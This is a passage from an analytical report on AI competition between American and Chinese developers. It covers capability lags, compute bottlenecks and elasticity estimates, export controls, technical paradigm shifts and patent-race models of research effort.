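The gap did shrink before that. On the same scores, Chinese developers took 18 months to pass GPT-4 (14 by Epoch's looser rule and earlier data) but only four to pass GPT-4o, which they did in September 2024. A likely reason is that the leaders had made almost no progress. In the year after GPT-4 came out, the best score on the index rose by only 0.3 points. The acceleration can't have been the cause, because it had barely begun when the gap shrank.

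After September 2024, the time lead held steady but the capability gap grew, because six and a half months of progress added about 3 points at the old pace and adds between 7 and 8 at the new one. This fits the cases in which each developer has to make the same advances itself or copying takes a fixed time. A speed-up shared by all developers should have cut the time lead by more than half.

We can't infer much from these data about what happens when AI does most of the research. The acceleration in them began with reasoning models, a method that followers could copy within months. The speed-up from AI that METR measured at Anthropic in October 2026 is too recent to have affected any of the ten lags. By mid-August, no Chinese model had passed the next American record, set by GPT-5.4 Pro more than five months earlier.

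## Scarce complements: how compute, experiments and factories limit divergence

Even a developer with far better AI than its rival needs chips to run experiments, factories to build what its AI designs, and time to test the results. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. A scarce complement limits how much the leader gains from its better AI, and therefore how far ahead it can get.

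### How one scarce input can shrink a lead

Economists often model this with the constant-elasticity production function. Let K be the computing power a developer uses for research, L its research labor (human or AI), and Y the resulting speed of software progress. With equal weights on the two inputs,

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a lack of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

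Suppose σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

When compute is the bottleneck, a lead in AI labor adds little to output, while a lead in compute raises output almost proportionally. If both developers have 1 unit of compute, a leader with 1,000 units of AI labor has an output of 1.998 and a follower with 10 units has an output of 1.818. The leader has a hundred times as much labor but only 10% more output, and neither developer can exceed 2 by adding labor. If the leader also has ten times as much compute, its output rises to about 19.8, which is about 11 times the follower's.

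The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. The ceiling is the most that unlimited labor could speed up research with compute fixed, starting from 1 unit of each input.

| Elasticity | Ceiling | Leader's speed advantage, equal compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 3.8 | 22 |
| 1 | none | 10 | 32 |
| 2.58 | none | 72 | 77 |

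These ratios compare speeds, not capabilities. If two developers have equal compute and so much AI labor that only compute limits them, they progress equally fast at any given level of software. The leader's head start therefore stays the same length in time, while the capability ratio shrinks as improvements get harder to find. But suppose the leader has ten times the compute, and ten times as many experiments produce ten times the progress. The follower then needs ten months to do what the leader does in one. If it copies nothing, its lag grows by nine months for every month the leader works.

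AI researchers and experiments both run on chips, so the two inputs aren't really separate. A developer with ten times as many chips can have ten times as many of each, which in this model makes it ten times as fast whatever the elasticity. The elasticity matters most when a developer's advantage is in software, which gives it more or better AI researchers but may not give it more useful experiments.

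### Do experiments hold back AI research?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what the elasticity, σ, implies for self-improvement. If σ is above 1, software progress can accelerate whenever the returns to research, r, are above 1. If σ is below 1, software progress can accelerate without limit only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

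They then tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more research compute per employee, that would suggest they could easily substitute compute for researchers. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

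Whitfill and Wu also counted frontier experiments instead of raw compute, reasoning that researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models. They measured this number by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

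A made-up example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, chips become ten times cheaper, and a company buys 100 times as much research compute per employee. The company seems to be readily replacing labor with compute, and the elasticity is 2. But suppose its largest training run has also grown 100-fold. The company can then run only as many frontier experiments per employee as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. It didn't replace any experiments with labor despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0.

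It is hard to say which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second estimate also has a serious weakness, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the estimate depends entirely on how the companies' headcounts changed with prices. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

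The first estimate is not very stable either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. That is below the theoretical threshold of 1, but the practical difference might be small, since with equal weights research could still become more than 300 times faster before it reached its ceiling.

Davidson had made the case against a compute bottleneck four months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed out that the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. Davidson found that implausible because he thought so much talent could surely speed up progress more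 than tenfold, by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and running many at a smaller scale.

He also doubted that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research:

- They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure what happens when a company adds more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.
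- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around an input that has become abundant. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

More efficient software also lets a developer run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this doesn't ease the compute constraint, because better software also makes frontier models more capable, and experiments have to keep up with them. Davidson had anticipated this objection, noting that over the previous decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, unless researchers also got better at learning from small experiments,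 in which case AI might too.

Davidson guessed that the elasticity was between about 0.83 and 1. He thought the difference within that range would matter little early in an explosion, but with a thousand times as much labor, research becomes about 10 times faster at 0.83 and 32 times faster at 1. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software gains alone would multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year.

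Scarce compute can prevent an explosion even without imposing a hard ceiling. At an elasticity of exactly 1, whether an explosion happens depends on r multiplied by labor's weight in research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which reduces the effective returns to about a third of r, below 1. It proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress they make. This would be much more informative than another analysis of company accounts, because companies' spending on chips depends on many things besides prices.

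### Weak links in the wider economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a similar argument about automation in general. They treat production as a long list of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Every task is then a weak link, because its limited productivity keeps total output finite even if all the other tasks become infinitely productive.

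Suppose production consists of ten equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The leader's AI does nine of them at a productivity of 1,000 and the follower's does them at 10, but both still need people for the tenth, at a productivity of 1. The leader produces 9.9 and the follower 5.3. If the leader then automates the tenth task at a productivity of 1,000, its output rises to 1,000, about 190 times the follower's. So a bottleneck like the tenth task may only delay divergence, and a lead that looked unimportant for years could suddenly matter a great deal.

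In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US private-sector productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no further tasks. This supports the idea that growth depends on automating new tasks, but the figure is shaky because they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks businesses had automated each year, which they call a "heroic measurement". The 2060 date also comes from calibrating the model to past automation, so it is weak evidence about AI that learns new tasks much faster than earlier machines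 did.

In other models, the outcome depends on how fast automation spreads to new tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI does more research per chip and also reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. That could remove the human bottleneck, but the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

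Weak links limit what an AI can produce more than what it can destroy. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link can be very harmful when everything depends on the weakest one. A leading developer whose AI was superhuman only at hacking would get little economic growth from it but might be able to do enormous harm.

### Limits that both sides face and limits that one side controls

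Some physical limits are the same for everyone. A drug trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse, and engineers can't know how often a new robot breaks down until it has been running for a while. If the leader's AI designs a drug in a day and the follower's takes a month, the leader gains 29 days in a process that may then take both five years. Being better at design hardly matters, though the leader keeps any head start it had when the trials began. AI could help plan tests and simulate some of them, but it can't speed up the changes in patients that a trial has to observe.

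The effect of other limits depends on who owns the scarce resources. A country with more robots, laboratories and factories can build more prototypes and test them at the same time. If these are scarce, a leader that has most of them can turn a modest lead in AI into a large lead in production, but if it has few, a follower with worse AI and more factories may produce more.

American data centers used an estimated 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with 140 in China, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. But China is adding generating capacity very quickly, which could help it narrow the AI gap with the US, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026).

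As a made-up example, suppose the United States has chips for 10 units of compute but power for only 6, while China has chips for 1 unit and power for 8. The American advantage is 6 to 1. More American power stations would increase it to as much as 10 to 1, but it wouldn't change if China built more. Abundant electricity does help China use less energy-efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

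Making those chips also requires several scarce inputs. Epoch AI found that the main limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside a chip's processor. It expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Huawei's manufacturer can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it packs transistors only about half as densely as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Even if Huawei had enough memory, its less advanced processors would therefore limit it. If it used only Chinese memory, its output could still be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

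### How unequal compute is

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing capacity for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They inferred how much power the buildings could use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and which chips were probably inside from estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time. They estimated the capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip used as a common unit), with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

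The gap in total chip output is even wider than the gap between single sites, which could be a misleading guide to a whole country because China might spread its chips over many smaller sites. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is roughly seven times as powerful on paper.

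Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so the difference in the compute they have is smaller. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the overall American advantage at about 9 to 1. The gap between individual companies is narrower because the American total is split among more of them. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If four such Chinese companies pooled their chips, they would have more compute than any one of their American rivals.

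Parrack thinks a 3.5-to-1 compute advantage might make research about 1.9 times faster, roughly the square root of 3.5, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A Chinese developer that copied nothing would then fall almost 11 months further behind each year. But Chinese models stayed about six and a half months behind the American models released between September 2024 and February 2026. The difference in compute may have been smaller during that period, but the most likely explanation is that copying made up for much of it.

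Parrack argues that the compute advantage is also worth more than the lead in research. Even if both countries had equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as much of it. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for AI workers in the economy and the military. RAND's earlier commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar point about total compute, but it also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, which didn't happen. A country's advantage in deployed AI could therefore be much larger than comparing the best models suggests, although weak links would limit what the extra AI workers could produce.

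### What export controls have done

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The controls on machines seem to have worked well, since Epoch AI expects that China won't have its own advanced machines for printing circuits until after 2030. The controls on chips have been less effective. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is about five times the power capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger. Even Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

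Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centers. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, issued a rule requiring a license for data centers that use controlled chips to provide significant compute to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies operating there.

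Legal chip sales could have a large effect in the other direction. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared letting Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers with strictly enforcing controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales. Strict enforcement would raise the American compute advantage in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. The advantage in 2030 would also depend on how well China's own chip industry did.

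| American policy | Advantage in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rent compute to Chinese companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce controls strictly | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Critics such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang argue that tighter controls would make China develop its own chips faster. If strict enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the advantage in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy, and the tighter controls would have given the United States a larger advantage for only a few years. Those years could still be the important ones if AI automates research before 2030. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Parrack's estimate, doubling the compute gap in 2027 would slow a follower's research by a factor of about 1.4 relative to the leader's, so work that would have taken it six months would take eight and a half.

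## Whether new technical paradigms reset leadership

The leader's advantage in chips, data and know-how depends on the method of building AI that it acquired them for. If someone finds a much better method that needs little of these resources, a lead that took years to build could disappear within months. But the new method could also extend the lead if the leader finds it first, or if it works best for whoever has the most chips.

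A paradigm shift is a change in the main method of building AI that lowers the value of skill and equipment tied to the old method. Not every big advance does this. In 1986, the management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished advances that build on what existing companies know (competence-enhancing) from those that require new skills (competence-destroying). They expected competence-enhancing advances to strengthen existing companies and competence-destroying ones to bring in many new companies. According to AcaWiki's entry on *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, data on airlines, cement and minicomputers supported both predictions, though the airlines had no competence-destroying advances.

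*Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) quotes Tushman and Anderson's test for a major advance: "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive". A new method can pass this test and still favor the companies that were best at the old one.

### Why a leader might miss the next method

A company that already sells the best product gains less from replacing it than a newcomer would. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a leader earns $10 billion a year from its current AI, and a new method would earn $15 billion a year for a company with the market to itself. A newcomer that took over the market would gain the whole $15 billion. The leader would gain only $5 billion, because the new AI's sales would replace the old one's.

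The argument assumes that the leader keeps its $10 billion if it does nothing. Suppose instead that a newcomer with the new method would take part of the market, earning $6 billion and leaving the leader with $4 billion. Getting the method first is then worth $11 billion to the leader and $6 billion to the newcomer, so the leader should try harder to get it.

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) describes two results from this literature. An established monopolist innovates before its rivals if everybody knows exactly what research will produce. If research is uncertain, the monopolist may make less effort than its rivals, because it keeps earning money from the old product until somebody succeeds. This disincentive, called the replacement effect, is probably weak in AI at present, since OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that neither can protect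 its sales by holding back. It would matter more for a leader that was far ahead.

Brezis and colleagues explain overtaking in another way. In their model, Britain leads the United States in manufacturing, and the productivity of a country's workers is

A₁(K) with the old technology, and A₂(K) with the new one

where K is the country's experience with that technology. Productivity rises with experience, but more and more slowly. The new technology is better if a country has equal experience with both. Britain, however, has a lot of experience with the old technology and none with the new one, so A₂(0) is lower than its current A₁(K). A British manufacturer that switched would lose money.

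American wages are lower, so an American manufacturer can make a profit at lower productivity. If the world spends 60% of its income on manufactured goods, British wages in the model are 1.5 times American wages. The new technology is then profitable in America if it is at least two-thirds as productive as the old one is in Britain. Americans adopt it, gain experience and may eventually overtake the British. America would then have the higher wages, so Britain could overtake it when the next technology arrives.

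For this to happen, the difference in wages must be large, the new technology must look worse at first but end up much better, and experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one. New AI methods often start out worse, but the wage condition fits AI poorly. Developers spend heavily on chips, which followers can't buy more cheaply than the leader, and Chinese developers' lower salaries cover only part of the difference.

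Manufacturers in the model also have a reason to wait that AI developers mostly lack. Each manufacturer learns from all the others in its country, so none gains by switching early to a new method. An AI developer can keep much of what it learns to itself for some months, so it may accept poor results for a while if it expects the new method to surpass the old one.

Researchers' habits could still hold a leader back. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company, argues that today's methods work so well that researchers keep making progress by adjusting them and have little reason to look for others. Its chief technology officer, Llion Jones, helped invent the transformer, the neural network design that current AI systems use. Jones thinks the transformer's success has stifled the freedom that made its invention possible. Sakana AI made this argument while announcing a group that looks for alternatives,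 so it has an interest in the argument being accepted.

### Why a leader might keep its place

A newcomer with a better method needs other things to turn it into a successful product, which Rothaermel and Hill call complementary assets. EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE Medical Systems, which already had an excellent reputation for hospital equipment. Rothaermel and Hill argued that an advance that makes existing companies' skills obsolete hurts those companies as a group if newcomers can get complementary assets on the open market, but helps the existing companies if the assets are specialized and hard to build. Their data from four industries over 26 years broadly supported this.

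Anyone can rent chips, but few can rent enough to compete with the largest developers. If a new method still needed huge numbers of chips, the leader would therefore keep a strong advantage, even if it had to learn the method from scratch.

The leader can also buy the newcomer. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, point out that a sale is natural because a monopolist earns more than two competitors combined. In the example above, the leader would earn $15 billion a year if it alone had the new method, while the two companies would earn $10 billion between them if they competed. Any price equivalent to $6 billion to $11 billion a year would make both better off. If several large developers made offers, the newcomer could ask for more, and the buyer might not be the company that was ahead.

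Large companies already invest in possible challengers. Mirendil, an AI laboratory that opened in June 2026, raised $1 billion five months later from investors including Google (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Mirendil's chief executive used to co-lead a team at Google DeepMind. A minority stake could make a later purchase or partnership easier, but it doesn't give Google control of what Mirendil discovers.

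Companies may be able to gain new skills by hiring and copying, without a purchase. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two major changes in how companies discover cancer drugs. It argues that predicting who will do better research requires knowing who can get the new skill, as well as how much of the old skill has lost its value. An AI leader that can hire people who understand a new method might lose most of its old advantages and still stay ahead.

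### A model of random shifts

Suppose that major new methods arrive at random, on average λ times a year. The leader is the first to make each one work at scale with probability p, which adds b months to its lead. Otherwise a rival gets there first, and the leader loses a fraction f of its lead. Between these events the lead grows by g months a year, perhaps because the leader has more chips. The expected lead, L, then changes at the rate

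L′ = g + λpb − λ(1 − p)fL

It settles where the gains and losses balance:

L = (g/λ + pb) / ((1 − p)f)

The fraction f is large for a competence-destroying shift and close to zero for an advance that mostly reuses what the leader has. The table gives the model's long-run expected lead in months. It uses made-up values: b is one month, g is one month a year, and a rival's discovery erases half the lead.

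| Leader's chance of finding each new method | One every two years | One every six months | One every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 22 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 58 | 28 | 20 |

More frequent shifts shorten the lead in every row because they leave the leader less time to rebuild it, but they don't reduce it to zero. As new methods arrive more often, the expected lead approaches pb/((1 − p)f), which depends on who finds them but not on how often they arrive. With these values, that limit is two months for a leader that finds half of the new methods and 18 months for one that finds 90%.

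The largest numbers in the table would take many years to reach. With a new method every six months and a 90% chance of finding each one, a six-month lead grows to an average of only about ten months in the first two years. The model also can't describe a follower overtaking the leader, which would require f to be above 1 and p to refer to a different company afterward.

### What if AI does the searching?

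AI researchers could make new methods more frequent and concentrate the search for them inside the company with the best AI. In the table, a leader that finds half of all new methods has an expected lead of 10 months if they come every two years and 4 months if they come every six months. At the faster pace, the expected lead returns to 10 months if the leader finds 75% of new methods, and reaches 28 months if it finds 90%.

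This calculation assumes that each discovery still adds a full month to the lead. If AI makes copying four times faster too, each discovery may add only a quarter of a month. The leader's chance would then have to rise to about 86% to keep the lead at 10 months.

Automation could raise the leader's chance of finding each new method before any rival does. Suppose the leader puts 3.5 times as much effort into the search as each of ten rivals. That ratio is about the compute advantage that Parrack estimated for a leading American developer over a Chinese one. If the chance of success is proportional to effort, the leader finds 26% of new methods first. If AI then makes its search ten times as productive before any rival automates, it finds 78% first. In the model, its expected lead would rise from about 6 months to 11.5 months, even if new methods also arrived every six months instead of every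 two years.

But parallel searches may overlap, so that the chance of success rises only with the square root of effort. In that case, automation raises the leader's share from 16% to 37%, and its expected lead falls from about 5 months to 3. The same tenfold advantage in search could lengthen or shorten the lead, depending on how quickly returns to searching diminish. They might diminish especially quickly for automated researchers, since thousands of copies of one model could all miss the same idea.

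The leader's advantage in search would also shrink as rivals automated their own research. Gul notes that the American frontier is largely a contest between three companies, while China has dozens. Many of the Chinese companies probably work on similar ideas, but their number makes a surprise more likely. Before 2025, hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund.

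### The transformer: invented by one company, exploited by another

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Google had been investing in neural networks for years and had already developed its own AI chips, so it had most of what it needed to exploit the idea. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), the company's co-founder admits that Google underinvested in computing power for the transformer and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI was willing to release a chatbot, and it had hired some of Google's people, including Ilya Sutskever.

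The idea was never exclusive to OpenAI, because anybody could read the paper, but for a while OpenAI had a much better version of it. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Google's best model scored only 115 two months later. Anthropic matched GPT-4 after 11.5 months and Google after 14. Google first had the highest score overall in March 2025, two years after GPT-4 came out, and held that position for 16 days.

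This case supports the idea that a successful company can neglect a new method, but it doesn't fit the leapfrogging model well, because Google's experience was of some use for building transformers and Google had the money to try. Its fear of embarrassing itself is closer to the replacement effect, since an established company has more to lose from a bad product than a newcomer.

Google's recovery supports the case for entrenchment. Brin credits its long investment in research, chips and data centers, which very few other companies could match. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). Nobody can test that claim, but Google's earlier investments make it plausible. Even so, Google's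 delay gave OpenAI time to become a lasting competitor.

### Reasoning models: exclusive for about four months

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning models on September 12, 2024, Anthropic led Epoch's index by only about a point. The new method gave OpenAI a clear lead, with o1-mini beating Anthropic's best score by 6.6 points, more than a year of progress at the earlier pace.

In Epoch's data, the first reasoning model from a developer other than OpenAI was DeepSeek-R1, which came out 130 days after o1-preview. Google released one the next day, and Anthropic released one in February 2025. R1 beat o1-mini but not the full o1, released in December 2024.

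| Date | Event | Lead over the best Chinese model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2024 | The day before o1-mini | 4.7 |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-mini | 11.3 |
| January 19, 2025 | The day before R1 | 9.6 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 3.0 |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 7.3 |

The scores are uncertain by a few points, but the swings are large enough to show the pattern. The American lead suddenly more than doubled, fell below its old level when DeepSeek copied the method, and grew again when OpenAI improved on it. Anyone who measured the lead only in January 2025 would have thought the new method had helped China catch up.

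Reasoning was a big advance, but the leading developers' existing resources kept most of their value because they trained reasoning models on the same kinds of chips, starting from ordinary language models. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a language model it had released less than a month earlier. Forethought describes R1 as the result of copying American training techniques and improving on them.

OpenAI stayed ahead long after the method had spread. It set 10 of the 12 records on Epoch's index from September 2024 to April 2026, and Google set the other two. Anthropic didn't set another record until June 2026, 21 months after losing first place. Four months of exclusivity can't explain all of OpenAI's lead. Half of OpenAI's records came from "Pro" versions, which use more computing power for each answer, so the count partly reflects what OpenAI chose to sell.

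### The candidates of 2026

Investors are betting heavily on another shift. Founder Park's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the investment firm Leonis Capital, counts 119 new research-first laboratories that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, an average of about $800 million each. Most have no revenue. The funding shows that many investors think newcomers have a chance, but it isn't evidence that any newcomer has found a better method.

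Flapping Airplanes, an AI lab that dates from late 2025, wants to train AI with less data and computing power. It has raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If it succeeds, the effect on leadership will depend on whether adding more chips stops improving the models its method produces. If so, the leaders' data centers will lose much of their value for training. Otherwise, a leader that copied the method could use far more computing power and get a better model than Flapping Airplanes.

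Jerry Tworek was one of OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning, the technique behind its reasoning models. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that Tworek now thinks the technique hasn't led to human-level AI, and that he has left OpenAI to work on a new architecture with a former senior Google researcher.

Another candidate is Nested Learning, a design Google researchers have proposed because current models tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, according to 新智元's *终结Transformer统治！清华姚班校友出手，剑指AI「灾难性遗忘」* (2026). The researchers tested it in a model called Hope. Google published the idea, as it did with the transformer, so other developers can try it too.

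None of these candidates had changed who led Epoch's index by September 2026, so nobody can yet say how long any of them would stay exclusive to one developer. In July, Thinking Machines, which had raised $2 billion before it had a product, released its first models to appear on the index. The better of them scored about as high as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then 11 months old. This suggests that money and well-known researchers aren't enough for a developer to overtake the leaders if its method is much like theirs.

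The new laboratories may still lower the leaders' chance of finding the next method by hiring away the people most likely to find it. Brin credits Jeff Dean with building up Google's whole neural network effort. Dean has since left to found Discovery Loop, which Founder Park says was planning to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion.

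## How leaders and followers change their effort as the gap changes

A developer that falls behind may work harder to catch up, or may decide that the race is lost and spend its money on something else. Its choice affects the lead, because a follower that cuts its research effort takes longer to reach the leader's current level. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s in models of patent races, in which companies pay for research and the first to make a discovery gets most of the reward.

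### When a tiny head start is enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a follower gives up. In its simplest model, two companies pay the same amount for each month of research, and a company's chance of making the discovery rises with the number of months it has already worked. The patent is worth enough to cover one company's research costs, but not the costs of both.

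If both companies carry on, the leader is the first to gain enough experience to break even against an active rival. From then on the leader won't quit, so the follower, which would still lose money by continuing, has to. Both companies can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start, however small the leader's advantage, even though the discovery depends partly on luck and the follower might have made it first.

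This result holds only if the follower can't overtake the leader in experience. In a second version, a company has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. A follower that makes the preliminary invention first becomes the favorite, so a follower may have reason to stay in the race. A follower may also keep going if the companies see each other's efforts only after a delay, because it can catch up before the leader responds. AI developers hide much of their research, which by this reasoning encourages followers to keep going.

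Once a follower has given up, the leader has little reason to hurry. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds luck, and in its main model the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro found much the same for a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), where both companies step up their research if the follower draws level.

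### A short race, solved from the end

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing. In each round, both decide how much to spend, and each developer's chance of winning the round is its share of the total spending. The winner of the round moves one step closer to the finish.

Backward induction means working out the last round first, then using the answer to work out the round before it. A developer's stake in a round is how much better off it would be if it won the round than if it lost. If the leader's stake is a and the follower's is b, neither can do better than to spend

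leader: a²b / (a + b)²  follower: ab² / (a + b)²

Each developer's share of the spending then equals its share of the stakes.

If both need one more step, each has a stake of 100. Each spends 25 and wins half the time, for an expected profit of 50 − 25 = 25.

Now suppose the follower needs two steps and the leader still needs one. The leader gets 100 if it wins the round and can expect 25 if it loses, because the two are then level, so its stake is 75. The follower can expect 25 if it wins and gets nothing if it loses, so its stake is 25. The leader spends 14.1 and the follower 4.7, which leaves the follower an expected profit of 1.6. A follower that needs three steps would have to win a round to reach a position worth only 1.6, so it spends almost nothing.

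| Steps the follower needs | Leader spends this round | Follower spends this round | Leader's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 99.4% |

If coin tosses decided the rounds, the leader would win 75% of the time from one step ahead and 87.5% from two. Its chances are better than that because the follower tries less hard when it is behind. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and it appears in *Racing Under Uncertainty* and similar models. The follower never quits altogether, because it can always spend a tiny amount. But if each developer had to pay 2 per round to stay in, a follower one step behind would expect to lose money and would drop out, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' model.

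Real people seem less easily discouraged than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), players invested most when they were tied, leaders invested less and followers least, which matches the theory. An earlier experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory only limited support. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race didn't come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. So the direction of the effect in the table is plausible, but its size is probably exaggerated.

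### What keeps a follower trying

In the example, a follower two steps behind spends 0.07. Suppose instead that a new technical method would make the leader's extra steps worthless, so that the follower could draw level by winning one round. The follower would then have as much to gain as one that is a single step behind. It would spend 4.7, about 70 times as much, and the leader would have to spend ten times as much as before.

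A prize for second place encourages a follower only if the follower has to earn it. If the loser gets 50 whatever it does, both developers have half as much to gain from winning, and both halve their spending. Suppose instead that a follower gets 10 for each step it completes short of the finish, perhaps because customers will pay for its improved AI even though it isn't the best. A follower two steps behind then spends 2.6 instead of 0.07.

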